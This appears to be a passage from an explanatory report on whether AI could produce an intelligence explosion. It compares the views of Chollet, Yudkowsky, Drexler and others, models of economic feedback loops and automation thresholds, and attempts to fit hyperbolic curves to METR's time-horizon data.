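Vinding's more direct evidence comes from recent decades. Computers have long been far better than people at arithmetic and memory, and scientists use them everywhere, yet world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. He regards each such trend as weak evidence by itself. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that people still had to do the rest of the work. If a project consists of equal tasks done in sequence and computers do half of them instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at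 99% a hundred times. Progress could therefore still accelerate sharply when machines can do nearly everything, even though decades of superhuman arithmetic caused no explosion.

### Chollet's argument that civilisation improves itself

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a brain is one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment is what currently limits human intelligence. Crivello quotes his summary of this argument in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet also argued that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own, and that if anything does, it will be civilisation as a whole.

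François Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real, but says it typically does not lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part makes another the bottleneck (AI Podcast interview clip, *François Chollet*). Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects human intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI, but linearly, as he thinks science has progressed.

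Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains patterns, so it is not an average of all possible worlds. A method that estimates a coin's bias from earlier tosses does much better than always guessing 50–50 if the coin is biased, and hardly worse if it is fair. Human intelligence has limits, but unlike an octopus's, it is general enough to work on the Moon.

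Chollet's other evidence was that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to the part of the brain that handles vision, which does not develop properly without light in childhood. Human brains did not evolve to develop without light or other people, because both were always present. This dependence is a feature of human brains that other minds may not share.

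The claim about single brains is also weaker than it sounds, because a person cannot copy herself, edit her neurons or work for a thousand years, as an AI system might. An AI system would also not have to start from nothing, because it could use all the research that civilisation had already published. Even if civilisation produced the first such system, it might contribute little to later ones.

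Whether science has progressed linearly depends on the measure. If Chollet is counting significant discoveries, a steady number each year can still produce exponential growth in what people can do, provided each discovery multiplies earlier gains, as in Moravec's first model. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is better, but it requires an estimate of how much they slow growth. A bottleneck could make growth linear, or it could only lower the growth exponent from 1.5 to 1.2, and growth would still be hyperbolic.

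### Drexler's many services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler describes recursive improvement without any self-improving agent. AI research consists of many limited tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs, training models and testing the results. Different AI systems could take over each task, and none would need to rewrite itself or pursue long-term goals. Together they would provide AI services, including the development of new ones, and better services would speed up the research that produces the next.

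Drexler's account separates the feedback loop in Good's machine from the single agent at its centre. The loop could still be fast, because many narrow services could supply the research labour in Jones's equation as well as one general mind could. If the return to research were above 1 and nothing else ran short, these services could also produce hyperbolic growth.

A common objection to Drexler's view is that one general system may outperform many specialised ones, because what it learns in one task helps with others. Later large language models fit this objection fairly well, since a single model can translate, write software and answer questions. But a company can still use such a model as a set of services, giving it one limited task at a time and letting people decide what to do with the results. Drexler also says little about ownership. If one laboratory ran all the services and kept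 the improvements, the explosion would be local even though no single agent was responsible.

### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from joining minds into larger social units. Among primates, they write, intelligence rose with the size of the group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy could coordinate people over longer periods than any one person could manage alone. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the whole economy, and the researchers consider the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe.

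Proponents of this view expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. In some groups, one person would direct many agents, and in others, many people and agents would work together. Agents could also copy themselves, divide up a problem and recombine the results. The essay cites experiments in which a single model's written reasoning takes the form of a debate.

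The essay's account of the past is plausible, but it leaves out a point Yudkowsky would stress, that some change in the brain had to come before language and writing could have their effect. Chimpanzees raised among people have access to human society and still do not become scientists. The essay's prediction also follows only if AI development repeats the earlier pattern, which is the point in dispute. The essay gives no rate of growth, so its prediction is compatible with any of the three shapes.

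### Which claims are about facts?

These writers agree on more of the past than of the future.

| | Claim about the past | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Innovations leaked, so small teams with better tools did not take over | The whole economy speeds up, doubling in a year or less |
| Vinding | Tools and culture advanced while brains stayed the same | Growth stays close to existing trends |
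| Chollet | Civilisation improved itself without exploding | Progress stays roughly linear |
| Drexler | AI development already consists of many separate tasks | Many services automate AI research, perhaps very quickly |
| Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas | New social units produced earlier leaps in intelligence | People and AI agents produce the next leap together |

Only Vinding and Chollet predict no great acceleration. Someone who accepts the whole-system view from Hanson or Drexler has no reason to expect more time to prepare. The view also does not guarantee people a place in the system. Yudkowsky points out that in a global explosion, AI systems might trade improvements mostly with one another and leave people behind, as a poor country can fall behind when its laws keep investors out.

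Other claims are about how to define intelligence. Chollet says it belongs to a whole situation, and the Google researchers say human intelligence is already collective. Both are reasonable ways to use the word. Someone could accept both and still expect one laboratory's algorithms to improve a thousandfold in a year, or could define intelligence as a property of individual minds and expect chip shortages to prevent such an improvement.

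### Does the social origin of human ability bind machines?

People had to store knowledge in a society because each person learns slowly, communicates slowly and dies. AI systems are free of some of these limits. A company can copy a trained model as quickly as a file, and the copy doesn't have to spend years learning as a person does. A model trained on the writing of millions of people also carries part of their culture. The fact that its knowledge came from a society doesn't show that it needs the same society to make further progress.

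Sharing what copies learn after training is harder. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of two image-generating models with the same design and training data, which developers had then adjusted for different purposes. Averaging the two models' weights, the numbers inside them, can combine what they learned. One reader doubted that this would work for other kinds of model. Where it works, a laboratory with many versions of one model has an advantage over a group of laboratories with unrelated ones. This is close to the barrier Yudkowsky expected in 2008, although published methods can still cross it.

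Learning in simulation is the strongest example against the social view. People took centuries to develop the strategies of Go and passed them on through teachers and records of games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and learned to play far better than any person. Yudkowsky adds that humanity also taught itself, since it had no outside civilization to learn from.

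Go has fixed rules, though, and a computer can simulate it perfectly with little computation. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, began by learning from human games. An AI cannot discover an unknown chemical reaction by playing against itself, because nobody has a complete simulator for chemistry. AI research lies somewhere between Go and chemistry. Its experiments run on computers and many produce a clear score, but each can take weeks and a great many chips. AI systems can therefore do without human teachers more easily than they can do without equipment. The strongest remaining version of the whole-system argument is that progress requires chips, experiments and money, which does not depend on minds being social by nature.

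### Is a laboratory with a million copies one agent or a society?

A million copies of one model would start with the same knowledge and blind spots, and they might also pursue one goal without competing for pay or credit. Yudkowsky thinks people quarrel within groups because of how they evolved, and he contrasts them with insect colonies, whose members share interests much more closely. His use of "agency" also includes well-coordinated groups, and he told Chollet that it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred if it behaves coherently from the outside.

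Even perfectly loyal copies would still face Trammell's limit on parallel work. Dividing and combining their work would be a problem of organisation, which research on teams and institutions could help to solve. Google's three researchers would therefore have good reason to call the group a society.

Both descriptions can be accurate, and choosing between them would not settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which depends on how widely discoveries spread. A company that keeps a better training method secret and uses it to build its next model has a local lead, even if a million copies of its current model helped find the method. If the method reaches every rival within weeks, the whole field has improved, even if a single machine found it alone.

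## What happens when chips, revenue and other industries join the loop?

Even a laboratory that keeps its discoveries secret buys chips from other companies and needs customers or investors to pay for them. These dependencies can form their own loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make AI better. Economists have recently worked out when such a loop would lead to runaway growth.

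### Two industries that speed each other up

Take software and chip design as two industries, each with its own level of technology. Suppose a 1% higher level in either one raises its own yearly output of improvements by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%.

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Extra software improvements per year | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Extra chip improvements per year | 0.4% | 0.7% |

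If only one of the two industries improves, its growth exponent is 0.7, so its growth rate falls as it advances. If both get 1% better, each produces 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1% more improvements. The exponent for the pair is therefore 1.1, and growth is hyperbolic because the exponent is above 1.

With more industries and unequal links, the general method is to treat the table as a matrix and find its largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a particular mix of gains without changing its proportions. In this table, equal gains in both industries are multiplied by 1.1, while a gain in one and an equal loss in the other are multiplied by 0.3. The mix with the largest factor comes to dominate, so that factor acts as the growth exponent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates without outside help when the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

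Suppose both industries start at 1 and initially grow by 25% a year, compounding continuously.

| Year | One industry, with the other standing still | Each industry, when both advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 18 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 51 | 1 million |
| 40 | 102 | infinite |

For an explosion, the links between industries have to run in both directions. When two industries each have a feedback of 0.7 on their own, the largest eigenvalue is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two cross effects. If better chips helped software with a strength of 0.8 but better software did nothing for chips, the eigenvalue would stay at 0.7. A return effect of 0.1 would raise it to 0.98, and one of 0.2 would raise it to 1.1. AI has always depended heavily on chips, but to produce an explosion it also has to speed up chip production or bring in revenue to buy more chips.

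The test does not depend on who owns the industries. The eigenvalue would be the same whether one company owned both or thousands of firms shared them, provided the improvements spread equally well.

### How much automation would tip an economy?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole economy. Its model has several sectors, including AI software and computer hardware. AI systems do a share of the tasks in each sector and people do the rest. The sectors reinforce one another because research in one can make research in others more productive, and because higher output pays for more research.

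Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that three things decide whether growth becomes explosive in a simple version of this economy: labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does. They take the second from studies of past progress. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13%.

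A rough calculation with figures from earlier sections explains why the threshold is so low. Let the return to research be 5 for chips and 0.3 for technology in the economy as a whole, as before, and 1 for AI software, the rough value that Cunningham and colleagues use. Let labour receive 60% of income. Now suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the amount of AI labour doubles. The combined labour of people and machines rises by f doublings. In time, this has the following effects:

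- Chips improve by 5f doublings.
- AI software improves by f doublings.
- Output of goods and services rises by f doublings directly, and by a further 0.5f because technology in general improves and firms invest more.

Better chips, more efficient software and a larger budget all let the economy run more AI labour. Together they add 7.5f doublings. If that is more than the one doubling that started the process, the loop gain is above 1 and growth accelerates. The threshold is f = 1/7.5, or about 13%.

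Chips account for most of this. In the rough calculation, automating a given share of chip research contributes five times as much as automating the same share of production. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio higher, at about ten. Chip research has had unusually high returns, so automating even a small share of it has a large effect.

Below the threshold, the economy still relies on a growing number of people, and the loop multiplies the growth they produce. The multiple rises slowly at first and then very steeply.

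| Share of tasks AI does | Long-run growth rate, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |
| 12% | 8.8 times |
| 13.3% or more | keeps rising |

These figures also come from the rough calculation. In the full model, growth doubles at 8%, which Davidson and colleagues describe as most of the way to an explosion. It would not feel that way to someone living through it, because growth would have risen only from, say, 2% to 4% a year.

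### A singularity within six years

In the paper's best-known result, Davidson and colleagues simulate AI doing all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and report that output reaches infinity within six years.

In the rough calculation, fully automated software research contributes a gain of 1, which is exactly the threshold and would produce exponential growth. Five per cent automation elsewhere contributes 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, and with that alone growth would die out. The total of 1.33 is above the threshold, so automation in the rest of the economy could make up the difference if a software explosion fell slightly short.

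The result is sensitive to the return to software research. If it were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.93, and growth would settle at a steady rate. The date is even more sensitive. Davidson and colleagues call the six-year simulation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration and warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity. The example with two industries had an eigenvalue of 1.1 and took 40 years. If both industries had started by tripling every year, it would have taken about nine.

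The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. The authors consider them important in reality and treat them separately.

### Three ways for better AI to pay for itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework for a single AI company as well as for a whole economy. In the company version, output means the company's revenue, which pays for chips and data. They add up three channels through which a gain in AI can lead to further gains:

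uv/(1−d) + mt + mue/(1−d) > 1

The first term is the research loop from earlier sections. In it, u is the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms, v is the percentage gain in yearly algorithmic improvements from 1% more capability, and d is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. Dividing by 1 − d converts a faster flow of improvements into the higher level of efficiency it eventually supports.

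The other two terms involve money. A 1% gain in capability raises revenue by m%. Revenue buys more data and computing for training, and t measures how strongly the two together raise capability. Revenue also buys computing for research, to run experiments and AI researchers, and e measures how strongly that computing raises yearly algorithmic improvements.

In the earlier invented example, u = 0.5, v = 0.8 and d = 0.3, and the research loop was too weak to accelerate. If we add the invented values m = 0.4, t = 0.7 and e = 0.6, progress accelerates once money is included in the loop.

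| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI does more research | 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Revenue buys training computing and data | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Revenue buys research computing | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Total | | 1.02 |

If capability had half as much effect on revenue, the total would be 0.80. Cunningham and colleagues' tentative calibration puts the research channel below 1, so the money channels could matter a great deal at present.

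The second channel involves no AI research. A company could sell its model, buy more chips, train a larger model with the same algorithms and sell that one for more. If mt alone were above 1, capability would accelerate even if no AI system helped design another. This would be an explosion without recursive self-improvement in Good's sense, and it would depend on customers and chip makers.

The formula assumes that purchases of chips and data rise in proportion to revenue. That is reasonable for one company, whose orders hardly affect the price of chips. If every AI company expanded at once, they would bid against each other, and some of the extra revenue would go into higher prices instead of more computing. An economy-wide version of the formula therefore has to include the chip industry's ability to expand.

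The channels can also differ in strength. AI might improve fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making training code more efficient, while improving slowly at the messier work that most customers would pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Here v would be high and m low, so algorithms could improve quickly without much effect on the economy, and revenue would add little to the loop.

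### Software, chip design and factories

A loop's strength is a poor guide to its speed. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, distinguishes three cases in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a software explosion, AI improves only the algorithms. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also manufacture the chips, so the loop includes factories and the industries that supply them.

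| Type | What each trip around the loop has to wait for | Main inputs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs | Chips, electricity, money |
| AI technology | Also new chip designs, and factories' first production of them | Factories, electricity, money |
| Full stack | Also construction of factories and power plants | Land, raw materials |

Suppose each trip around a loop doubles effective computing, and that a trip takes three months for software, a year for chip designs and three years for factories. After three years, software has multiplied effective computing by 4,096, chip designs by 8 and factories by 2. These times are invented, but their order is hard to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

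The software loop is faster than the chip loop, but on the figures used above, research on chips has had about five times the return of research on AI software. Software could therefore drive the first part of an acceleration and then level off, while chips drove a slower but longer one. If software reached its ceiling after a thousandfold gain, its rapid progress would last about two and a half years in this example. After that, the pace would depend on chip designers and builders.

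Software might also need new chips sooner than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly when laboratories train very large models. In their extreme illustration, capability is the amount of training computing multiplied by either that amount or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability at 10,000, because computing is still the smaller number. If computing then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. Under these assumptions, a software explosion on fixed chips would stall, although the better algorithms would make each new chip more valuable. The true relationship is probably less extreme, and laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large models simply because they were building large models.

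The supply of chips can grow quickly for a time even if factories are slow to build. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. People and existing firms achieved this, presumably in part by moving money and manufacturing capacity from other uses. Once most of the suitable capacity already makes AI chips, further growth has to come from new plants, and the construction times in the full-stack loop begin to matter.

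### When the slowest task sets the pace

The 13% threshold depends on an economic model called Cobb–Douglas, which assumes that a large enough quantity of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of any other. If AI does 13% of the tasks and the amount of AI labour rises a thousandfold, total effective labour rises about 2.5-fold. If AI labour rises a millionfold, the total rises about sixfold, and it can keep rising without limit even though the same number of people still do the other 87% of the tasks.

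In many kinds of work, the tasks are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the others, so the slowest ones hold back the whole. A drug company with unlimited chemists, for example, still has to run clinical trials.

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, of the research equation) calculates how tight this limit could be. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) divides research into tasks for machines and tasks for people. In its main example, machines account for a third of research spending, and people and machines work as though in sequence, so the time a project takes is the sum of the times for its tasks. Jones then asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do.

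Infinitely good machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast. In this example, if the budget is split to give the fastest progress, each task's share of the time equals its share of the spending. Machines account for a third of both. Removing a third of the time makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the freed third of the budget buys 1.5 times as much human labour for the remaining tasks, so the total is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI can replace only half of the machine spending, because the rest goes on microscopes, buildings and materials, the maximum is 1.44.

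The limit rises rapidly when AI also takes over tasks from people.

| Share of people's research tasks taken over | Maximum speed-up, with infinitely good machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 100% | no limit |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do, however capable it is. If AI took over 80%, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as today to reach the same speed-up. Extending AI to more tasks usually helps more than improving it at tasks it can already do.

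These numbers depend on how strongly the tasks complement each other, which nobody knows for AI research. Benjamin Jones also considers a somewhat weaker bottleneck, which would raise the first row of the table from 2.25 to about 3.4. He expects AI's effect to vary by field. Very capable AI could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. Progress might accelerate only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

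This is a bigger problem for the whole-system loops than for software. A full-stack explosion needs faster progress in mining, construction and electricity as well as in algorithms, and any of them could slow the rest. But software also has slow components. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than others, producing spurts of progress that stall when the parts it helps less with become the bottleneck.

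Some of the slowest sectors may stay slow because customers prefer to be served by people. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that machines can make coffee, yet many people still pay for a person to operate one. Such preferences could limit how fast measured output grows. They would do much less to slow a loop between chip factories and data centres, where customers don't need to be served by a person.

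### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti made a related argument in their 2026 paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, in which weak links "tame the growth explosion", as the subtitle puts it. According to Davidson and colleagues, the paper describes an "endogenous dampening". As AI workers become plentiful, each further 1% of them adds a smaller percentage to output, because the tasks that only people can do have become the constraint. As this elasticity falls, AI-driven growth trails off. In the eigenvalue test, the numbers in the matrix shrink over time, so an economy's eigenvalue can start above 1 and end below it.

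Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Plentiful AI labour lowers the elasticity, but each newly automated task raises it again.

Benjamin Jones's main example gives a rough idea of how quickly research would have to be automated for progress to become infinite. Its maximum speed-up is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks left to people, so halving that share makes research four times as fast. If the share halved every year, the pace of research would quadruple every year, which would give roughly exponential progress with a fixed research budget. Infinite progress would require the share to reach zero at a finite date.

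So the weak-links argument does not rule out very rapid growth, but an explosion would require AI to keep automating the remaining work, including the parts that had resisted it longest. Automating 13% of tasks and then stopping would not be enough. All of these models assume a speed of automation rather than predict it, and they differ on explosive growth largely because they assume different speeds.

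### RAND's tool and agent economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses a simulation to compare two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them, so the size of the human population remains a bottleneck. In Agent World, AI systems can do everything people do at least as well, and their owners can copy them. "Agent" here means AI that works without supervision. In both worlds, progress comes from an entire economy rather than a single system.

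Sytsma simulates each world from 2025 to 2045 many times, varying the assumptions. Agent World's economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2045 it is on average three to four times as large. The median growth advantage is 2.6 points. The averages are pulled up by a few runs in which Agent World's economy becomes several orders of magnitude larger.

The size of the effect depends on how thoroughly agents replace people in research. When agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. Partial replacement brings much smaller gains, as the weak-links argument implies. The two most important inputs are how many agents a given amount of computing can run and what share of its output the economy invests in computing. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents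 are inefficient and computing is scarce.

The model assumes from the start that tools leave the human bottleneck in place and agents remove it, so it cannot show that replacing people causes an explosion. Its more informative result is that, even with this assumption, growth in Agent World averages only 4–6% a year, far below the 30% that defines explosive growth. Copyable workers are not enough to produce explosive growth if the economy builds computers too slowly to run them.

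Sytsma also assumes that developers make the agents safe and deploy them successfully. He estimates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would make sense only if the benefits outside the model, such as safety and stability, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. This estimate covers the economic incentive to build such agents but not the risk of building them.

### Is the money loop already running?

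Part of the loop through revenue is visible, as more capable models are attracting more paying customers and AI companies are buying more chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI companies' revenue was growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. The stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year.

But revenue does not yet pay for most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues say that the laboratories' budgets come largely from investors acting on their expectations. The similar growth rates of revenue and computing therefore do not show that one causes the other. Investors could be responding to revenue, to new models, or to a general belief in AI that each new model happens to confirm.

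Expectations can still complete the loop, because the formula measures how much a gain in capability increases a company's budget, whether the money comes from customers or investors. Investors can speed up the loop by paying for the next data centre before the current model has earned anything. But the loop then depends on investors' opinions, so budgets could fall while revenue was still rising if a new model disappointed them. Cunningham and colleagues want estimates of how financing costs respond to changes in capability, which would show how strong this part of the loop is.

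The loop is much harder to see in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. These figures may understate AI's value, because people also benefit from chatbots that cost them little or nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study which found that these benefits substantially exceed the AI companies' revenues, but benefits that users don't pay for give the companies no money to buy chips.

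The gap between the company loop and the economy-wide loop cannot last forever. Spending that starts at 1% of an economy and triples every year would exceed the whole economy in just over four years. Investors and customers can sustain recent growth for a while by moving money from other uses. After that, either growth in AI spending slows or AI makes the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first possibility as running out of GDP. That slowdown could stop an acceleration even if every new model were worth what its developer paid for it.

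Opposition to building data centres could slow the loop earlier. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

Heavy spending ahead of revenue may be justified. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates AI automation and investment across the economy, justifies much larger investments than companies were making at the time. AI-driven growth in the model also surges more easily than its builders had expected. Other economists expect so little growth from AI that such investment would be hard to recover. Daron Acemoglu, for example, thinks AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. The strength of today's money loop depends partly on which forecast investors believe, because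 those who believe GATE's would keep buying chips through several years of losses, while those who believe Acemoglu's would stop now.

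## Do measured AI trends bend like a hyperbola?

If any of these feedback loops were already producing hyperbolic growth, each doubling in measured AI capabilities should take less time than the last. People most often look for this in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

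The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and gave three doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The periods overlap, so the table contains only one observation, that the horizon has grown much faster since 2024 than before. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, or only about a third of a doubling.

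The shorter recent doubling time could reflect hyperbolic growth, a lasting switch to a faster exponential, or a temporary burst. METR's first report on the time horizon suggested that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. To see how these explanations differ, suppose the horizon is five hours, roughly where it stood at the end of 2025, and has recently been doubling every three months.

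| Months later | Burst ends, doublings take 7 months again | New exponential, doublings take 3 months | Hyperbola (p = 2), next doubling takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 | 6.7 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 5 | 8.2 hours | 16 hours | 30 hours |
| 6 | 9.1 hours | 20 hours | infinite |
| 12 | 16 hours | 80 hours | – |

In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which counts against an immediate return to the old pace. But on its page of latest figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The exponential and the hyperbola separate clearly only at about that length, so the measurements become unreliable just where they would start to distinguish the two.

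### Fitting a hyperbola to the time horizon

After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 fitted a hyperbola to the data in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. The formula was

H = K/(t₁ − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, t₁ is the date of the asymptote, K sets the scale and q sets how the curve approaches infinity. It came from an analogy with the physics of phase transitions, in which some quantities go to infinity at a critical point. It is also the solution of the general growth equation with p = 1 + 1/q, so q = 1 is the hyperbola from the first worked example and a larger q means a milder one.

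Valentin2026 reported that even the q = 1 hyperbola had a third of the exponential's error, but another user, gjm, found that the comparison was unfair. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to the horizons depends mostly on the newest models, because a half-hour error on a two-hour horizon outweighs any error on a horizon of a few seconds. A fit to the logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Valentin2026 then scored both curves by their errors on the horizons, which favoured the hyperbola.

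When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted better when gjm used the logarithms of the horizons. Valentin2026 agreed and corrected the post. METR had already found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025.

A mild hyperbola could still fit about as well as an exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the newer data with a method from educational testing that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. An exponential, two more flexible curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off all fit about equally well. On average, the exponential reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, and the accelerating curves reach it in December 2029 and June 2030. The curve that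 levels off almost never reaches even a month. The analysis also tried a curve with an asymptote, but the data contained almost no information about the asymptote's date, so the estimate barely moved from the date assumed at the start.

Some researchers see a slowdown in the same series. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds that the steepest point has already passed. METR responds to such fits by saying that it has seen no evidence of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The estimated date of a hyperbola's asymptote is sensitive to small changes in the same way.

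### Two doublings from infinity

A simpler test needs no curve fitting. With q = 1, the horizon's next doubling takes half of the time remaining before the asymptote, so the asymptote is two current doubling times away. With q = 2, the next doubling takes 29% of the remaining time, so the asymptote is 3.4 current doubling times away. In general, the asymptote is 1/(1 − 2^(−1/q)) current doubling times away.

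The last column below applies this to METR's 89-day doubling time, counting from 29 January 2026, when METR published it. The second-to-last column gives the dates from Valentin2026's fits.

| q | Growth exponent p | Each doubling is shorter by | Asymptote in the LessWrong fit | Asymptote from the 89-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 6 November 2025 | late July 2026 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% | 6 May 2026 | late November 2026 |
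| 3 | 1.33 | 21% | 15 November 2026 | April 2027 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 16% | 29 May 2027 | August 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 13% | 11 December 2027 | December 2027 |

The dates for q = 1 and q = 2 have passed in both columns, and the models METR tests still fail at many tasks. The q = 1 hyperbola would still fail with a longer doubling time. The reanalysis of METR's data gives 4.3 months, which would put the asymptote in mid-October 2026. The 89-day figure is also a two-year average. On a hyperbola, the latest doubling would have been faster than average, so the asymptote should have come even sooner.

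Valentin2026 had favoured values of q up to 3, assuming that the horizon would become infinite within a few months of reaching one month. Of these values, only q = 3 remains possible, and only in the last column. The milder hyperbolas also remain possible, as does a curve that followed a steep hyperbola for a while and then left it, as would happen if generation times stopped shrinking.

### The curve in AI 2027

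The best-known forecast to use a curve of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. An accompanying model of when AI would be able to do all of a leading company's coding gave roughly equal weight to an exponential and a super-exponential version. In the super-exponential version, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time starts at 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. This is a hyperbola with q of about 6.6 and a growth exponent of about 1.15.

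In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal objected that the asymptote comes after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work would still reach an infinite horizon on the same day. The forecasters also treated the 10% figure as certain, although the result depends heavily on it. Once they added their allowance for AI speeding up research, the model's central curve no longer matched the historical data.

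To show how little the past data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached a horizon of a few months.

The modelers accepted some of this criticism. They traced the poor match with history largely to a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing that and other errors moved one modeler's median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They also agreed that many curves fit the data, but they defended the super-exponential shape and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that a system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes carry over from one long task to another,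 so later doublings should be easier.

They answered the nanosecond objection by tying the doubling time to capability instead of the calendar. If doublings get 10% shorter as the horizon rises, they must get longer as it falls. A system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the asymptote would be far away. This is a good answer for someone who already accepts the curve, but it provides no evidence for the 10%.

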